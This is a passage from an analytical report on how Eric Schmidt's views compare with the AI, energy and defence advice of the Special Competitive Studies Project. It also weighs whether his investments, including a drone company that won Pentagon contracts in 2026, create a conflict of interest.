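SCSP was already working on a different approach, in which government would regulate AI. A one-page summary, *Options for an AI Governance Entity* (2023), has the date 4 May in its file name, about ten days before the broadcast. The full *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023) followed in June. SCSP thought existing regulators could identify the most consequential uses of AI in their own fields and write rules for them. A new federal authority could support those regulators or regulate AI directly. It might be an independent agency, an office in a body such as the Commerce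 Department, or a unit in the Executive Office of the President, though that unit could only coordinate, not regulate.

SCSP did not choose between these options, but it thought carefully about how to keep regulators independent of the industry. Permanent civil servants would have fewer conflicts of interest but would lose touch with fast-moving companies. Fellows on loan from industry would know more, but they might take a competitor's secrets back to their old employer. SCSP also worried that an authority funded by company fees might cater to the companies. Schmidt's proposal takes the opposite starting point by having the companies draft the first rules, though both approaches end with some government regulation.

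The gap between SCSP's positions and Schmidt's later narrowed. In September 2023 SCSP suggested only that the government consider a central AI authority "over time", and by January 2025, in *AI Governance* (2025), it was asking the new administration to streamline the rules and remove bureaucratic barriers. Schmidt's view may have prevailed, but SCSP also had reason to adapt its advice to a president-elect who wanted less regulation.

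SCSP took up electricity before Schmidt did. New Space Economy's *Next Generation Energy Action Plan (SCSP 2024)* summarises SCSP's plan for the United States to lead in new energy technologies and to reduce China's hold on minerals, solar panels and batteries. At the April 2025 House hearing, Schmidt focused on how much power was needed and how soon. He said data centres would need another 29 gigawatts by 2027 and 67 more by 2030 (a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt), and he wanted power from any source, renewable or not. That July he called electricity the "natural limit" on AI, according to Smith's *Ex-Google CEO says superintelligence is tech's holy grail* (2025).

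The two positions are compatible, though SCSP focuses on who leads in energy technology and Schmidt on how soon power will be available. SCSP has since published work on nuclear fusion supply chains, which is part of its own longer-term agenda and will do little to ease the shortage Schmidt described.

### Why do they agree so often?

The AGI memo would be hard to explain if Schmidt directed SCSP's conclusions. He may have approved it and then changed his mind, left the subject to his staff, or not read it. In any case, nobody made SCSP change its advice to match his paper after the paper appeared.

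The memo seems to have come from the staff. It opens by promising an "AGI Presidency", which echoes the title of a September 2024 *Foreign Policy* article by Bajraktari that the memo cites. The staff are also credited with writing the big reports. *Offset-X Evolved* lists eight authors, and Schmidt is not among them. SCSP held 26 panel meetings and consulted more than 225 experts for its first report, though this doesn't show who made the final decisions.

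Shared history explains SCSP's defence positions better than Schmidt's direction does. The Pentagon's last offset strategy was largely Work's project when he was deputy secretary of defence, and Manea (2025), in *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari*, notes that Bajraktari held several leadership posts under Work. SCSP's panel presented Offset-X as a successor to the earlier offsets and analysed the war in Ukraine with a framework from a 2017 interview with Work. Schmidt brought publicity and first-hand observations, but the idea predated his involvement. Schmidt and Bajraktari also trace their views on AI and China to their time at the NSCAI.

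SCSP's view of China was also common in Washington, and SCSP would probably have held something like it under almost any chair acceptable to both parties. In July 2022, before SCSP's first report, Representative Darin LaHood told an audience at Brookings (2022) that China was "threat one, two, and three", and that human rights, security and economic hawks in Congress had all "found each other". Two years later, CSIS's *Staying Ahead in the Global Technology Race* (2024) described a "surprising consensus" across American politics that the old economic policies had left the country vulnerable, principally to China. An outside summary of SCSP's 2024 strategy, *Eric Schmidt's blueprint for US technology strategy*, treated the strategy as fairly mainstream.

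But Schmidt helped to make that view mainstream, so some of the consensus that SCSP shares with Washington comes from his own earlier work. He had spent five years on government advisory bodies by the time SCSP began, and The Wire China's *The Bridge Builder* (2022) reported that many observers thought him unique for the results he had achieved.

Schmidt's direct influence is clearest in small things, such as a borrowed phrase and a trip report. The disagreements over AGI and regulation suggest that SCSP's staff have real freedom over methods. They are weaker evidence that staff can question the premise that America must beat China in technology, which Schmidt and SCSP have shared from the start and which underlies SCSP's whole programme. A report that questioned this premise would be a better test of SCSP's independence.

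## Do Schmidt's investments create a conflict of interest?

Schmidt's investments create a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, because they give him a financial reason to prefer some conclusions to others, whether or not it sways him. He funds and chairs an organisation that urges the government to spend more on AI, chips and defence technology, and he owns or backs companies that could earn more if it does. The published evidence doesn't show that his investments have changed SCSP's advice or that the advice has won contracts for his companies, which would be more serious charges.

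Much of that evidence concerns his earlier government posts or his other ventures. The closest link between his business and SCSP's work is a drone company he founded in 2023, which won large Pentagon orders in 2026.

### Investments during the NSCAI

In October 2022 CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the NSCAI. One was Beacon, which uses AI to manage freight. He had told the government about this investment, but the public learned of it only later. CNBC found no sign that he had broken ethics rules. A week later the news site Protocol reported that Innovation Endeavors, a venture capital firm he co-founded, had backed several federal contractors. Duality Technologies won contracts from the Pentagon's research agency while he led the commission, and the Air Force chose Rebellion Defense for software work worth up to $950 million.

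Senator Elizabeth Warren (2022) raised both reports in a letter to the defence secretary. She saw a "clear conflict of interest" because the commission wanted far more federal spending on AI while Schmidt and his business partners had put over $2 billion into AI companies. She asked whether the Pentagon had known about Beacon, whether it had advised him to sell his stake or stand aside, and whether it had excused him from any ethics rules.

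The reports show that he held the stakes, but not that the commission's advice led to any of the contracts. His best-known interest was in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and was much larger than a stake in a start-up. In 2019 he still owned more than $5.3 billion of Alphabet shares.

His defenders can reasonably point out that a commission on AI needs people who understand the industry, and that such people usually have a financial stake in it. Several other commissioners worked for companies that sell computing to the government. The need for expertise was a good reason to appoint Schmidt, but it doesn't justify keeping his investments from the public.

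Neither news report was about SCSP, but both are relevant because Schmidt now faces fewer rules. Members of federal advisory boards are special government employees. As Warren explained, they must disclose their finances and stay out of particular matters that affect them, and violating the criminal conflict-of-interest statute carries a penalty of up to five years in prison. While Schmidt led the Defense Innovation Board, he said he was not allowed to hear briefings about Google's business with the Pentagon. These rules don't apply to the chair of a private think tank.

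### Chips and a Chinese investment fund

The Tech Transparency Project, a research group critical of large technology companies, has investigated Schmidt more than once. It belongs to a non-profit watchdog, the Campaign for Accountability, and began as the Google Transparency Project. Oracle, which was then fighting Google in court, acknowledged in 2016 that it had helped fund that project. The group relies largely on public records that others can check, but its inferences tend to be unfavorable to Schmidt and warrant more caution.

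The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* (July 2023) draws on White House meeting records, lobbying disclosures and documents from non-profits. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52 billion for the American chip industry. Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader in the Senate, said in 2019 that he had received input from Schmidt on an early version. In 2021 Schmidt said the NSCAI had "played a big role" in getting the bill through the Senate. A year later he called the bill vital in a letter to *The Wall Street Journal* that did not mention his financial interest.

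The Schmidt Family Foundation, another of the couple's charities, held shares in Nvidia, Micron and other chip companies. Tomorrow Ventures, an investment firm Schmidt founded, held nearly a million shares in the chip company Navitas.

All this is good evidence that Schmidt influenced the law, partly because he said so himself. The evidence that he profited is weaker. Gains on the foundation's shares belong to the charity, and America's Frontier Fund, a non-profit investment fund with close ties to him, told the group it had not applied for or received money under the Act.

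SCSP had only a small role in the legislation, because the Senate had passed its version of the bill before SCSP existed. In October 2022, on a call to promote an SCSP report, Schmidt said that the Act was "just the beginning". This shows that he wanted more public spending and used SCSP to ask for it, but not that he had a particular company in mind.

Schmidt's spokesperson told the Tech Transparency Project that he had "fully complied with all necessary disclosure requirements" and had volunteered his time under both parties. If true, that answers an accusation of lawbreaking but not one of a conflict of interest, because a person can follow every disclosure rule and still stand to gain from his own advice.

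The Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt Cozies Up to China’s AI Industry* (April 2024) bears more directly on SCSP, because it concerns money invested by SCSP's parent, the Schmidt Fund. Tax filings show that in 2019 the Fund put nearly $17 million into a vehicle that feeds money to Hillhouse Capital, a Chinese private equity firm whose investments include Alibaba and Baidu. The Fund's most recent return at the time showed it still held more than $16 million in the vehicle. The Tech Transparency Project argued that Chinese AI companies might therefore be indirectly funding a think tank that warns against them. SCSP declined to comment.

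The holding is awkward for Schmidt, but it is poor evidence that his investments influence SCSP's positions. It made up only about 1% of the Fund's assets. It would also give him a reason to favor lenient policies toward China, whereas SCSP has called for strict export controls, which could hurt the companies Hillhouse owns.

The same investigation found emails from September 2019 in which Schmidt's staff asked the NSCAI to suggest people he could meet "in a personal capacity" in China. They copied Bajraktari, then the commission's executive director. The emails raise a fair question about the use of government staff for private business, but they predate SCSP by two years.

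### What did Schmidt disclose to Congress?

In May 2023 Schmidt testified for SCSP before the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Like other non-government witnesses, he had to file a "Truth in Testimony" form, which the House makes public. Witnesses must list federal contracts and grants, and certain foreign payments, if they relate to the hearing. They must also name any organisation they serve as a director, officer or adviser if it has an interest in the subject.

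Schmidt reported no related government money for himself or SCSP. He also named some of his business roles, including those at Hillspire, his family office; SandboxAQ, a quantum technology and AI company; Civis Analytics, a data company; and Rebellion Defense. He wrote that the list was not complete and that he had "numerous investments", some through funds that other people managed.

The form therefore showed that SCSP's chair had interests in defence and quantum technology, but not how large they were. Witnesses don't have to give the value of their stakes or name companies in which they only own shares. They must report federal contracts only for themselves and the body they represent, so Schmidt did not have to list any that Rebellion Defense held. The questions about China cover payments from Chinese sources, not investments there. The Schmidt Fund probably still held its Hillhouse stake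 when he testified, but he could answer every question truthfully without mentioning it.

So public disclosure only partly answers the charge, and it also goes out of date quickly. The 2023 form does not name the drone company Schmidt founded that year, and readers of an SCSP report are unlikely to look for a form filed with a House committee.

### His companies in 2026

Schmidt's main known interests in technology companies and investment firms are as follows:

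| Company | Business | Schmidt's role |
|---|---|---|
| Perennial Autonomy | Attack drones and drone interceptors | Founder and backer |
| Relativity Space | Rockets | Chief executive since March 2025, with a controlling stake |
| SandboxAQ | Quantum technology and AI | Chairman |
| Rebellion Defense | Military software | Director, officer or adviser in 2023 |
| Civis Analytics | Data analysis | Director, officer or adviser in 2023 |
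| Innovation Endeavors | Venture capital | Co-founder |
| Hillspire | Family office, with investments in more than 22 AI companies since 2019 | Runs it |

*Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy*, a PYMNTS summary of another outlet's report, gives a higher count of at least 57 AI investments by funds that he runs or has a stake in. That count is a poor measure of his own exposure because it includes funds in which he may be a minor investor.

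Relativity could gain from government launch contracts, but SCSP's main recommendations are not about rockets. SandboxAQ's business is closer to SCSP's work, and its chief executive, Jack Hidary, sits on SCSP's quantum commission. Other companies in the field also have seats, so it would be hard for SandboxAQ to steer the commission's strategy in its own favor. But all of these companies would benefit from a larger federal quantum budget, and a commission with so many members from the industry is unlikely to recommend a smaller one.

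### Drones: from recommendation to contract

In September 2025, SCSP asked in *Offset-X Evolved* for a Pentagon innovation fund and a military ready to fight with autonomous drones. Goldman (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war*, reported that Schmidt had made a blunter request that June at SCSP's AI+ Expo. He imagined a military built around surveillance and bomber drones, then said that many American companies wanted to build such systems and that some were exhibiting at the fair. He wanted "a small amount of the government's money" to go to their industry. Goldman does not mention Schmidt's own drone company, so it is unclear whether Schmidt told the audience about it.

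That company, Perennial Autonomy, began as Project Eagle and developed an interceptor drone called Merops, which Ukraine uses against Russia's Shahed attack drones. The American military became a major customer in 2026:

- In January the Pentagon's counter-drone task force gave the company a $5.2 million contract for another model, Bumblebee, according to Army Times (2026), in *Pentagon inks $500 million deal with Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone tech*.
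- Early in the Iran war the Army bought 13,000 Merops interceptors at about $15,000 each, or roughly $195 million in all.
- In May the task force awarded a contract for up to $500 million over three years.
- By October the Pentagon had ordered 8,000 attack drones through a competition called Drone Dominance.
- Also by October, Merops had become a "program of record", with an established place in the Army's plans and budget. That took 142 days, according to Newdick (2026), in *Army Explains How Merops Interceptor Drone Became Program Of Record*.

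Attributing this to SCSP's influence would require evidence that officials acted on its advice. The Pentagon launched Drone Dominance, a $1 billion programme, three months after *Offset-X Evolved* came out, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered a rapid expansion of small drones in July 2025, two months before the report.

The military also had strong reasons of its own to buy Merops. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon awards $500 million contract to Perennial Autonomy for counter-drone systems* reports the company's claim that the interceptor has brought down more than 4,000 Russian drones. The interceptor costs at most half as much as a Shahed, which Iran was using against American forces. Senator Wicker's office (2026), in *Chairman Wicker Commends Pentagon for Accelerating Counter Drone Production with New Contract*, praised the May contract on grounds of cost.

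They would also need evidence that Perennial gained something from the advice. There is little sign of favouritism. Drone Dominance bases the size of its orders on test results, and Perennial came first in the long-range strike category (Terrill, 2026, *Neros, Perennial Autonomy lead in Pentagon's drone competition*). A rival, Neros, won a larger order, for 14,000 drones. The Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 drones from all the winners (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program*), so Perennial's share was about 13%.

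The $500 million contract was not exceptional either. *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026) listed ten more companies with contracts of between $150 million and $500 million. These figures are maximums, and the Pentagon had committed only $50 million of the $4.15 billion available to those ten.

Judging every bid on merit wouldn't settle the question, because Perennial can still gain from a larger drone budget and from rules that exclude some of its competitors. Most of the start-ups competing for $300 million in drone contracts at first failed to meet a ban on Chinese-made parts, according to The Information's *Drone Startups Backed By Eric Schmidt and the Trump Family*. SCSP generally advises depending less on China, and a company that can do without Chinese parts benefits when the government adopts that policy.

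The hardest claim to prove would be that Schmidt's stake shaped SCSP's recommendations. Drafts or emails might show it, as might a proposal that suited only Perennial's products. The timing suggests that his beliefs came before his stake. SCSP proposed its original Offset-X strategy in October 2022, before Perennial existed, and Schmidt probably founded a drone company because he already thought drones would decide wars. He is also worth about $64 billion, so even a $500 million contract would add little to his fortune.

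By the time SCSP put autonomous drones at the centre of its defence advice, Schmidt, its chair, was in the business of selling them. He also signed the opening letter of the report that gave this advice. If the case for drones weakened, he would have more to lose by admitting it than a chair without a drone company.

### Could SCSP guard against the conflict?

SCSP's advisors come from both parties, which helps to answer a charge of party bias, but they are a weaker safeguard against financial bias. Michèle Flournoy, a member of SCSP's board of advisors, was also on the board of America's Frontier Fund when the Tech Transparency Project examined it, and several of SCSP's expert advisors are technology investors. Such people may be less likely than outsiders to object to calls for more public money for technology.

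SCSP could easily state Schmidt's relevant interests in each report, as medical journals do for their authors. A report on drones, for example, could note that SCSP's chair founded a company that sells drones to the Pentagon, so that readers can take this into account when judging the advice. Schmidt could also stay out of SCSP's work on drones and quantum technology, much as he had to stay out of Google's business with the Pentagon when he advised the government.
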